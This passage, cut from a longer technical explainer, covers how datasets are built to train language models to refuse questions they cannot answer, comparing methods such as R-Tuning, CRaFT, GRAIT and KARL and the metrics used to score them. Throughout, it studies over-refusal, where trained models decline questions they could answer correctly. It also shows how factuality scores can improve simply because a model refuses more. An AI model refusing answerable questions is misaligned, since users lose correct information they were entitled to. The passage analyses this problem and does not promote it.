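The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with refusals. Later papers often call this version R-Tuning, and it is similar to the Idk dataset.

### Llama 3: refuse only consistent errors

Meta's procedure for Llama 3 started from the model's own pretraining text.

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without the passage.
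4. Have Llama 3 judge each answer for correctness, using the passage as the reference, and for informativeness.
5. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the target.

The informativeness check separates false claims from replies that are vague or already admit ignorance. The Benedict question would probably get a refusal, but the Toledo question would not, because most of its answers are right.

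This rule assigns refusals only in the worst cases, while the Idk dataset assigns one to every question with even one wrong answer. The rule should therefore cause less over-refusal, but it also does less to prevent wrong answers to questions that the model gets wrong half the time. Meta's published description gives no results for this step alone.

Every fact in these questions appeared in the pretraining text, so some refusals may be for questions about facts that the model has stored but can't recall. Calderon and colleagues found that such recall failures are common in the strongest models. The passages can also be false, so Meta added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where errors are common.

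### Why do models refuse too much?

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. The first, called static conflict, arises when two questions have similar representations inside the model but the target for one is an answer and the target for the other is a refusal. The model then has little basis for telling them apart.

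Sampling noise alone can produce such conflicts. If the model answers each of two questions correctly 95% of the time, each question has about a 60% chance of getting ten right answers out of ten. The chance that one question counts as known and the other as unknown is then 48%.

Greedy decoding can make a model always refuse a question even when fewer than half of the relevant training targets are refusals. Suppose the model can't distinguish the Toledo question from a group of similar questions, and 40% of that group have refusal targets. SFT pushes the model towards refusing each of them with probability 0.4. If the answers to the Toledo question share the remaining 0.6 in their original proportions, Punta Gorda gets 0.36, Belmopan 0.18 and Dangriga 0.06. Refusal is the most likely response, so greedy decoding chooses it every time.

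This also shows why a fixed refusal is easy to learn. The model divides probability among the possible answers to a question, but every refusal example has the same target text. Learning that text lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, whereas the correct answers differ from question to question.

Using several wordings might weaken the effect. Zhang and colleagues used 16 different refusals in the replacement version of R-Tuning, and LLaMA-7B still answered only 9.6% of the MMLU questions in the subjects it had trained on. However, the original model got only 26.8% of these four-option questions right, barely better than guessing, so refusing most of them was reasonable. The experiment did not compare varied wordings with a single one.

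The second conflict, dynamic conflict, arises because the model changes during training, so a question may become answerable while its target remains a refusal. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again. On MMLU, 69% of the questions with a success rate below 0.5 improved, though this counts any increase in the probability of the right option, however small. On TriviaQA, only 12 to 23% of such questions improved, and some of that improvement may be chance variation between samples.

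Refusing may also be a general behaviour, so that training a model to refuse some questions readily makes it refuse others. *GRAIT*, a 2025 follow-up discussed below, estimated how much each refusal example would promote refusals of unknown and of known questions. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.886, so the examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions also tend to make it refuse known ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction in the model's internal representations. Safety refusals generalised to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse. A developer who trains one kind of refusal should therefore test whether the other has changed.

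### Choosing the refusal examples

Zhu and colleagues designed a method called CRaFT to remove both conflicts.

1. Sample ten answers per question, and record how many are correct and how similar they are to one another.
2. Fine-tune a trial copy of the model on questions it answers correctly and consistently, then repeat the measurements.
3. Discard questions below the known threshold unless their success rate fell in the trial.
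4. Keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones.

The last step widens the gap between the two groups, but it also removes confident mistakes from the refusal examples. The Benedict question would probably stay because its answers vary, while the Volvo question, which Meta's rule would turn into a refusal, would probably be removed. A confident mistake and a well-learned fact can look similar inside the model, so training it to refuse questions it gets confidently wrong may also make it refuse questions it answers correctly. Leaving these mistakes out reduces that risk, but the model then gets no training on some of its most misleading answers.

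CRaFT reduced errors more than it reduced over-refusal. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat originally got 54.0% of questions right and 46.0% wrong. After ordinary refusal training, which is based on correctness alone, it got 41.3% right and 18.3% wrong. After CRaFT, it got 38.5% right and 12.9% wrong. CRaFT scored better than ordinary refusal training on the paper's combined measure, although the model gave fewer correct answers.

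Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, selected refusal examples by their gradients. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss when the target for question $x$ is "I don't know", and let $\bar g_U$ and $\bar g_K$ be its averages over unknown and known questions. Two scores follow:

$$I_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_U\rangle, \qquad I_{\text{stable}}(x) = \langle g(x), \bar g_U - \bar g_K\rangle$$

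The first score estimates how much an example promotes refusals of unknown questions in general. GRAIT keeps the highest-scoring examples. The second score subtracts the effect on known questions, and GRAIT gives examples with higher second scores more weight in training.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The three fine-tuned versions were trained with LoRA on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using four refusals for every answer.

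| Method | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Prompt that asks for refusals | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Refusals for all unknown questions | 56.6 | 28.3 | 25.1 | 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 57.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 55.3 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 38.8 |

On TriviaQA, GRAIT cut wrong answers by 10 points compared with ordinary refusal training and lowered correct answers by only 1.3 points. Most of this improvement came from the choice of training examples. The weighting, meant to reduce over-refusal, added 0.3 to 1.7 points of correct answers across the two models and four test sets.

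The advantage did not carry over to Natural Questions. Prompting Llama 3 to refuse when it didn't know the answer produced almost the same number of wrong answers as GRAIT and 9 points more right ones. Cheng and colleagues had found that trained models did better than prompting on this test, but the truthful rate they used gives credit for every refusal of a question labelled unknown. A developer should try the prompt before building a dataset.

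The training method also mattered. In the 2024 experiments, which updated all the model's parameters, the same model answered 43.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 10.9% incorrectly after CRaFT. With LoRA in 2025, it answered 57.8% correctly and 27.7% incorrectly.

Zhu and colleagues also varied which known questions went into the GRAIT dataset. When they chose the questions with the highest success rates, Llama 3 got 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong on MMLU. With randomly chosen known questions, it got 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong, and with those that had the lowest success rates, it got 64.0% right and 25.3% wrong. Training only on very well-known answers teaches the model a clear distinction between answering and refusing, but gives it no examples of answering when it is only fairly likely to be right. Including less certain questions preserves more correct answers but allows more errors.

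Refusal targets can also depend on the documents in the prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training examples with both helpful and unhelpful documents. The target is an answer or a refusal, depending on what the model knows with and without the documents.

### Updating the labels during training

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed labels by using online reinforcement learning. At each step, the model generates a group of responses to a question. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn +1, and wrong answers and refusals both earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The rule applied to a question can change as the model improves, which addresses dynamic conflict.

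A fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer teaches the model to refuse before it has learned to recall more facts. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing always scores above average in those groups. In some runs the model ended up refusing everything, so all responses received the same reward and learning stopped. KARL delays this shift toward refusal with a first stage that rewards only correct answers on part of the data.

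The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training on Natural Questions.

| Method | Natural Questions, right | Refused | Wrong | TriviaQA, right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 1.3 | 27.1 |
| SFT with refusals | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 55.4 | 35.9 | 8.7 |
| DPO with refusals | 28.7 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 57.6 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| Online training, correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 76.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
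| Online training, fixed refusal reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 61.4 | 32.3 | 6.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 67.9 | 23.5 | 8.6 |

KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than SFT with refusals. It still over-refused, since the same model trained only to answer got 56.3% right on Natural Questions, 13.6 points more than with KARL. DPO again answered more questions than SFT, but most of the additional answers on Natural Questions were wrong.

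The results also show that refusals can extend to questions outside the training dataset. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the prompted model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly. After SFT with refusals on Natural Questions, it refused 87.8% of the questions. In the 2024 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3 refused only about 4% of ARC-Challenge questions after similar training on multiple-choice questions. A refusal dataset should therefore include the question formats that users will use.

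### Should the model state its confidence instead?

A refusal target discards information about how often the model answers correctly. Under the default Idk rule, questions with success rates of 0.1 and 0.8 will nearly always have the same target, even though the model usually answers the second correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in R-Tuning, whose model can only label its answers as sure or unsure, and suggest that a number would be more accurate.

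The sampled answers already supply a confidence level. For the Toledo question, the target could be "Punta Gorda, with about 60% confidence". A doctor and a quiz player could then apply different thresholds to the same answer. Graded targets would also reduce static conflict. If one question gets ten correct samples out of ten and a similar one gets nine, the targets would be 100% and 90%. The Idk rule would give the first an answer and the second a refusal. Sampling noise would still affect the percentages, but it would no longer turn an answer into a refusal.

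The main objection is that a stated confidence level may be wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models systematically overstated their confidence. For larger models, how often an answer recurred across samples was a much better guide to whether it was right. This favours training on measured success rates over asking an untrained model how sure it is. But the stated levels would still have to stay accurate on new kinds of question, and the predictions in the study by Kadavath and colleagues often did not.

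Moon tested a related approach. The model judged in a separate chat whether its answer was correct. A program converted the model's probability of saying "yes" into a calibrated confidence and withheld the answer if that confidence was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this beat telling the model to answer or abstain when the calibration used the test questions themselves. When calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than that instruction.

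Pan and colleagues tested 16 models and found that even accurate ones were unreliable at refusing the questions they would get wrong. Still, models do seem to use some internal sense of confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions with an added option to abstain, accounting for each question's difficulty. According to Moon, the study found that confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, caused it.

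A model that has a confidence estimate may not apply a threshold to it. Moon showed models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it under a stated threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. If confidence is available as a number, it is safer to have ordinary software compare it with the threshold.

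Stating a confidence also leaves the false answer in the response. Someone who reads "Louisiana, with about 5% confidence" may remember only Louisiana, and another program may copy the answer without the number. A refusal is the better target for the Benedict question, where the model has no useful answer. For the Toledo question, the model's most common answer is right and a refusal would hide it, so a stated confidence is better.

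## How does selection change the size and balance of the dataset?

Suppose a dataset builder starts with 1,000 questions. Filtering drops the questions the model can't answer correctly, so fewer than 1,000 examples remain. Relabelling keeps all 1,000 examples but makes a refusal the target for those questions. Pairing right answers with wrong ones can produce several thousand examples. Each method also changes how much of the training comes from easy, medium and hard questions, which the total number of examples doesn't show.

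### The expected yield of one question

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, keeping every correct answer from $n$ independent samples yields $np$ training targets on average.

For preference pairs, pick two different samples in order. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is $p(1-p)$, and there are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick them. The expected number of right-wrong pairs is therefore

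$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pairs}] = n(n-1)\,p(1-p)$$

A question yields no pairs if its samples are all right or all wrong. The chance that it yields at least one is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, the Toledo District question yields 6 correct targets and 21.6 pairs on average, and the chance of getting at least one pair is over 99%. The earlier example had 24 pairs because exactly six answers were right. The average is lower because lopsided samples, such as nine right and one wrong, yield fewer pairs.

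The number of correct targets rises steadily with the success rate, while the number of pairs peaks at a success rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Increasing the samples from 10 to 20 doubles the number of correct targets but multiplies the number of pairs by 4.2.

### A worked example

The table shows how many examples each rule produces on average from an invented set of 1,000 questions, assuming the model answers each question ten times and grading is perfect. Of these questions, 400 are easy for the model ($p = 0.95$), 300 are of medium difficulty ($p = 0.5$) and 300 are hard ($p = 0.02$).

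| Rule | Total | Easy | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer if all ten are correct | 240 | 240 | under 1 | 0 |
| One answer if at least five are correct | 587 | 400 | 187 | 0 |
| One answer if at least one is correct | 755 | 400 | 300 | 55 |
| Every correct answer | 5,360 | 3,800 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Every right-wrong pair | 8,990 | 1,710 | 6,750 | 530 |
| One pair per mixed question | 515 | 161 | 299 | 55 |

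The strictest filter removes 160 easy questions and nearly all the middling ones, although Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. Keeping every correct answer makes the dataset much larger, but 71% of the targets come from easy questions. When every right-wrong pair is kept, 75% of the examples come from middling questions. Hard questions make up 30% of the original set but at most 11% of any of these datasets.

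Relabelling keeps all 1,000 questions, and the threshold determines how many become refusals. If all ten answers must be correct, there are 760 refusals and 240 answers. About a fifth of those refusals are for questions the model gets right 95% of the time. Refusals fall to 413 if five correct answers are enough, and to 245 if one is enough, with nearly all of the 245 for hard questions.

The balance shifts again when a builder samples the model after each round of training. If training raises the success rate on a question from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of pairs from that question falls from 22.5 to 8.1. Wan and colleagues ran seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems, and their adaptive method drew fewer samples per prompt as the model's answers became more consistent.

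### Yields in real datasets

In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), Llama 3.2-3B answered each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and a judge model graded the answers. The questions came from HaluEval (a hallucination benchmark), MedQA (medical exam questions) and SciQ (science questions). The table shows what different selection rules would yield from 1,000 questions of each kind, calculated from the published success rates.

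| Yield per 1,000 questions | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with all five answers correct | 125 | 17 | 406 |
| Questions with at least one correct | 523 | 327 | 856 |
| Every correct answer | 1,560 | 650 | 3,267 |
| Every right-wrong pair | 1,940 | 1,487 | 2,200 |

A strict filter can nearly remove a subject from the dataset. If a builder combined 1,000 questions from each source and kept only those with five correct answers, medical questions would make up only 3% of the questions kept, but they would supply 26% of the right-wrong pairs.

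The grader also changes the balance. When the researchers replaced the judge with exact string matching, the share of SciQ questions with no correct answer rose from 14% to 40%. Many of the additional failures were probably correct answers worded differently. In a check on HaluEval and MedQA, the judge's grades matched a human annotator's on more than 93% of answers, compared with 63% and 71% for exact matching.

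Easy questions can dominate a dataset built from a model's correct answers. In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 mathematics problems to train a model for India's engineering entrance exam. The model solved 52% of the problems all four times, and these supplied 80% of the roughly 335,000 correct solutions. The researchers kept only a tenth of the solutions to these easy problems, reducing their share of the training data to about 29%.

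Long answers with graded scores can yield far more pairs, because two answers form a pair whenever their scores differ. With $m$ prompts, $n$ answers to each and $k$ tied pairs, the FactTune method of Tian and colleagues yields

$$m\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - k$$

Ten biographies for each of 288 people give at most 12,960 training pairs, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions give at most 13,500. Tian and colleagues chose these numbers of answers to keep the two datasets similar in size. Ten answers per medical question would have allowed up to 40,500 pairs. The data is less varied than the number of pairs suggests, since the biography pairs came from only 2,880 texts, each used in up to nine pairs.

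Filtering individual claims mostly shortens the answers. In the Recall Rewrite data for Qwen 3 4B, Becker and colleagues kept 87% of all claims. Of the 3,467 examples, 302 became refusals, and the average length of the others fell from 18.5 claims to 16.5. They also tried requiring both answers to support a claim on at least three of the five questions, which cut the average to 13.9 claims and the number of examples with an answer from 3,165 to 2,781.

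### What does moving the Idk threshold do?

The Idk training set of Cheng and colleagues has 78,899 questions at every threshold. (This may be a slip for 78,859, the number left after setting aside 8,763 of TriviaQA's 87,622 questions for validation.) At the default threshold, 45% of the test questions counted as known to the model. If the training questions were similar, the set had roughly 35,500 answers and 43,400 refusals. Filtering out the unknown questions would have left only the answers.

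Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on datasets with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. As the threshold rose, the data contained more refusals, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers and refused more of the questions labelled unknown. Its truthful rate, which adds correct answers to refusals of unknown questions, kept improving.

Part of this improvement probably comes from how it is measured. If the labels on the test questions change with the threshold, as the method of building the dataset implies, a higher threshold makes more refusals count as truthful. A model that refused everything would score 55% on the TriviaQA test at the default threshold. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, the same model would score 25% if one correct answer in ten were enough to count a question as known, 41% if five were needed and 76% if all ten were. The sweep shows that the threshold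 controls how cautious the model is, but not that 1.0 is the best setting. A fair comparison of thresholds would test every model against the same labels, or assign fixed penalties to wrong answers and refusals.

The balance also depends on the size of the model, because a larger model can answer more of the questions correctly. After SFT on their own Idk datasets, Llama-2-70b-chat refused 33% of the test questions and Llama-2-7b-chat refused 65%. A checkpoint can have a low validation loss and still refuse too often. For the larger model, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss tended to refuse many questions it could answer correctly, so Cheng and colleagues used the last checkpoint instead.

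### What if the labels come from another model?

Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on Idk datasets built for two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The table shows the results as percentages of all test questions. A question counts as known if Llama knew the answer.

| Dataset built for | Correct answers | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused | Wrong answers | Truthful rate |
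|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 | 74.8 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 | 69.0 |
| Baichuan | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 | 61.9 |

After training on Baichuan's dataset, Llama refused about 81% of the questions it knew, compared with 43% after training on its own dataset. It also gave fewer wrong answers, but only because it answered so few questions. Of the answers it gave, 83% were correct with its own dataset, 85% with Mistral's and 84% with Baichuan's.

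A model that refuses more often should normally keep the answers it is surest of, so its accuracy on the questions it still answers should rise. Llama's accuracy hardly rose, which suggests that the other models' labels taught it to refuse more often without teaching it which questions to refuse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own dataset. However, the Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained many refusals, and no run used Llama's own labels with the same number of refusals, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mismatched labels from that of a higher share of refusals.

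### Changing only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the same data, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model already knew all of the knowledge-dependent claims in the first version's answers, half of those in the second and none of those in the third. Claims that needed no stored knowledge stayed in every version. To reach each ratio, the researchers kept the largest random subset of an answer's claims that matched it.

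| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu, supported | WildHalu, refusals | Biographies, supported | Biographies, refusals | Biographies, correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

Unknown claims made the model less factual on both tests, and nearly all of the drop had occurred by the time they made up half of the knowledge-dependent claims. They also largely cancelled the effect of the training refusals. All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, but as the share of unknown claims rose, the number of people they refused to write about fell from 214 to 13 and then to 4, out of 500. Answers full of unknown claims apparently taught the model to write about unfamiliar people instead of refusing.

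The researchers did not control the length of the training answers. Answers got shorter as the share of known claims fell, because unknown claims are rarer. Length probably doesn't explain the main result. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, shorter training texts made models more factual, so shorter answers should have helped the models trained on unknown claims. But at 0% known claims, the shorter answers may have offset the additional harm from unknown claims, hiding a difference from the 50% version. The experiment also used only one base model and one instruction dataset.

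### Caps and difficulty bands

A cap limits how many examples each question can contribute. In the invented example, allowing at most two correct answers per question reduces the dataset from 5,360 examples to about 1,460, and the share from easy questions falls from 71% to 55%. The share from hard questions rises only from 1% to 4%, because a cap removes examples but doesn't add correct answers to questions the model rarely or never got right.

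Capping the number of correct answers kept per question loses little information when answers are short, because the discarded targets are mostly copies of the same text. With longer answers, a cap also discards different wordings. Zhang and colleagues found that using every correct answer instead of one per question raised their model's accuracy by only about a point.

Caps on pairs have a stronger effect on the balance. With ten samples, any question that has both right and wrong answers yields at least nine pairs, so a cap of eight pairs per question gives all these questions equal weight. In the example, the cap reduces the share of pairs from middling questions from 75% to 58% and raises the share from easy questions from 19% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues used the same cap with eight samples, which gave such questions nearly equal weight because each yields at least seven pairs.

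A builder can also sort questions into bands by success rate and choose how many to take from each, instead of capping every question. Gekhman and colleagues' results support including questions with middling success rates when the aim is more correct answers. The success rates should come from the model being trained. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) compares ways to order mathematics problems by difficulty. Ordering helped consistently only when difficulty was measured on the model itself, rather than rated by an external scoring model.

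According to the same paper, using too many bands leaves too few problems in each and makes the difficulty estimates unstable. Sampling noise is another reason to keep the bands wide, since an estimate from ten samples can easily put a question in the wrong band.

### Weighting questions instead of dropping them

A builder can also keep every question and change how much it counts in the loss. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tests a rule that favours familiar questions. With $S$ samples and a measured success rate of $\hat p$, the weight is

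$$w = \frac{S\hat p + 1}{S + 1}$$

With five samples per question, a question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. The target for the latter is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" token, so the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, but with less weight.

The researchers compared this rule with equal weights and with a reversed rule that favours unfamiliar questions. In each cell below, the first figure, calculated from the published success rates, is the share of total weight on examples with the "I don't know" token. The second is the share of correct test answers to which the trained model added the token.

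| Weighting | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour familiar questions | 19% / 11.4% | 41% / 21.6% | 3% / 3.7% |
| Equal weights | 48% / 22.3% | 67% / 41.8% | 14% / 8.0% |
| Favour unfamiliar questions | 65% / 25.5% | 76% / 45.9% | 32% / 11.1% |

Giving less weight to the "I don't know" examples reduced needless doubt in all three datasets. The token that signals doubt was also justified more often. With HaluEval, 92.1% of the answers carrying it were wrong when the weights favoured familiar questions, compared with 88.1% when the weights were equal.

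But the model probably also missed more errors. The published figures imply that it marked about 56% of its wrong HaluEval answers when the weights favoured familiar questions, compared with roughly 70% when the weights were equal, if accuracy in that case was about 30%. Favouring familiar questions therefore made the model less cautious as well as more precise. The weighting also changed the balance among the ordinary answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal share.

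For a builder who only wants more correct answers, weighting gave small gains. Without the special token, giving more weight to familiar questions raised Llama 3.2-3B's average accuracy on the three datasets to 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on questions the model already knew gave 36.9%. This filter beat ordinary fine-tuning on SciQ but did worse on the other two datasets, where it removed much more of the data. All the models trained for only three epochs, so the unknown facts had less time to do harm than in the long runs of Gekhman and colleagues.

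### More samples for hard questions

Caps, bands and weights can only remove or reweight answers a builder already has. Drawing more samples can fill some of the gaps, and the best evidence that this helps comes from mathematics. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined an existing dataset built with the same number of samples for every problem and found that it had no correct solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest of five levels.

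The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models fine-tuned on three datasets of about 590,000 solutions each. The first dataset came from ordinary sampling. For the second, sampling continued toward a quota of 40 correct solutions per problem. For the third, each problem's quota was proportional to its failure rate, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest. Some problems fell short of their quota.

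| Model | Ordinary sampling | Equal quotas | More for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

Since the datasets were the same size, the gains came from the balance. The gains shrank to about a point for the two stronger models, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the extensive mathematics in those models' pretraining. In small datasets that favoured hard problems, guaranteeing at least one solution to every problem raised accuracy on the easy school problems in GSM8K by about 8 points. Adding the same guarantee to ordinary sampling did little to improve accuracy on hard problems, which apparently need many solutions each.

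Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million solutions this way, which took about 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem, they estimate that around 5 million samples would still fill 90% of the equal quotas.

Staged sampling requires fewer samples when one correct answer per question is enough. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of making 2 attempts at each problem, then 10 more at the unsolved ones and 100 more at those still unsolved. In the invented set of 1,000 questions, this schedule would find a correct answer to about 969 questions with roughly 29,000 samples. Drawing 112 samples for every question would take 112,000 samples to answer the same number correctly.

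The benefit may not carry over to facts, because forty correct answers to the Toledo District question are all "Punta Gorda", whereas forty solutions to a mathematics problem can show different ways to reason. Repeating a short answer has much the same effect as giving it more weight, and in the weighting experiment, favouring unfamiliar questions increased needless doubt. A rare correct answer may also be a lucky guess.

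Grading errors add to the risk. When only 2% of sampled answers are right, a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones produces a set in which 34% of the accepted answers are wrong. Extra sampling of hard factual questions makes most sense when the grader is very reliable and there is some evidence that the model has stored the fact, such as a correct answer after thinking.

### Setting the share of refusals

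A builder who relabels unknown questions can also decide how many refusals to keep. For $A$ answers and a chosen refusal share $s$, the number of refusals is

$$R = A\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In the invented example, the strictest threshold gives 240 answers, so a half-and-half dataset can include only 240 of the 760 refusals. A simple way to choose the refusals is to use two thresholds. The builder could keep an answer if at least five of the ten samples are correct, use a refusal if none are, and leave out the questions in between. That gives 587 answers and about 245 refusals, and drops about 168 questions. Nearly all the refusals are for hard questions.

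Becker and colleagues' results roughly show how the number of refusals in the training data affects the model. With 302 refusals in the Recall Rewrite training data instead of 100, the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies instead of 66. The biographies contained about 1,800 fewer wrong claims, but also about 430 fewer correct ones. The same change raised the number of refusals on WildHalu only from 32 to 55.

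In the GRAIT experiments on TriviaQA, every version that Zhu and colleagues compared had the same ratio of refusals to answers, so the experiments tested which refusals to keep, not how many.

Even an equal number of answers and refusals doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse when it should. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on the model's associations with the subject from errors that don't. Naming BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus is probably an error of association. The researchers trained models on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 refusals, using refusals for questions that had produced only one kind of error. Models trained with refusals for errors without associations refused only 28% of the questions that produced errors of association. Models trained with refusals for errors of association refused only 33% of those questions. A builder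 should therefore check that the refusal examples cover both kinds of error, and measure the refusal rate for each kind separately after training.

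## Has the model become more accurate, or does it just say less?

On biographies, Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model, trained on answers stripped of claims it couldn't recall, scored 76.4%, while the same base model trained on ordinary reference text scored 34.1%. But the Recall Rewrite model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies and made 2,561 correct claims, compared with the other model's 5,061.

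A factuality score can rise without the model giving any more correct information. The model can refuse more requests, write shorter or vaguer answers that leave out the details it often gets wrong, or end up answering mostly about famous people and places, which it knew well before training. Fewer false statements therefore don't show that the model recalls more facts, though they may be what a developer wants.

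### Measures for short answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After refusal training, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and refuses 40. To find out how many correct answers were lost to refusals, an evaluator asks those 40 questions again and requires an answer to each. The model gets 15 right and 25 wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Right ÷ all questions | 60% | 45% |
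| Refusal rate | Refused ÷ all questions | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | Right ÷ (right + wrong) | 60% | 75% |
| Over-refusal | Refused but answerable ÷ all answerable | 0% | 25% |
| Net score | Right − wrong | 20 | 30 |

After training, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 60% to 75%, but the number of correct answers fell from 60 to 45 as the number of wrong answers fell from 40 to 15. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-c$, and an unanswered question scores 0, the trained model scores higher when $45 - 15c > 60 - 40c$, or $c > 0.6$.

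*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of research on refusals, lists more than a dozen measures of this kind. Several compare models at many refusal rates instead of one. The evaluator ranks a model's answers by confidence, withholds the least confident first, and plots accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered. In the example, if the untrained model withheld its 40 least confident answers and 45 of the remaining 60 were right, a confidence threshold would have done as well as the training.

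### When a refusal counts as a perfect answer

Longer answers need two more measures, the number of correct claims per response and the share of claims that the evidence supports. A refusal contains no claims, so the evaluator has to decide how to score it. The FActScore figures of Becker and colleagues count it as 100% supported, which can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, each asked for ten biographies:

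| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies written | 10 | 5 |
| Claims per biography | 20 | 10 |
| Correct claims per biography | 12 | 5 |
| Share of claims supported | 60% | 50% |
| Correct claims in total | 120 | 25 |
| Score with refusals counted as 100% | 60% | 75% |

Model B is less accurate and much less informative, but it gets the higher score. If the model refuses a fraction $r$ of requests and its written answers average a supported share $s$, the score is

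$$F = r + (1-r)s$$

For Recall Rewrite, $F$ = 0.764 and $r$ = 0.504, so $s$ is about 0.52. For the model trained on reference text, which refused only four biographies, $s$ is about 0.34. If that model had refused 252 biographies at random, its score would have risen from 34% to about 67%, even if the biographies it wrote were no more accurate. Refusals alone could therefore account for about 33 of the 42 points that Recall Rewrite gained over it.

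On WildHalu, which covers a broader range of subjects, the Recall Rewrite model refused only 55 of 500 prompts, and the score rose from 74.4% to 84.1%. By the same calculation, refusals account for less than 3 of those 9.7 points.

Becker and colleagues themselves warn that the higher score reflects a more conservative model, not better writing at equal coverage.

### Comparing answers about the same people

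Even the supported share can be misleading, because the two models didn't write about exactly the same people. Both wrote about 248 of them, and the published totals can be used to calculate how the reference-text model did on the others.

| People | Reference text, correct / wrong claims per biography | Recall Rewrite, correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| 248 whom both models wrote about | 14.7 / 15.6 | 10.3 / 8.0 |
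| 248 whom only the reference-text model wrote about | about 5.7 / 21 | Refused |

Across all the biographies each model wrote, the reference-text model averaged 10.2 correct claims and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3. But on the same people, Recall Rewrite averaged 4.4 fewer correct claims. Its overall average was as high only because it wrote about people the base model knew better.

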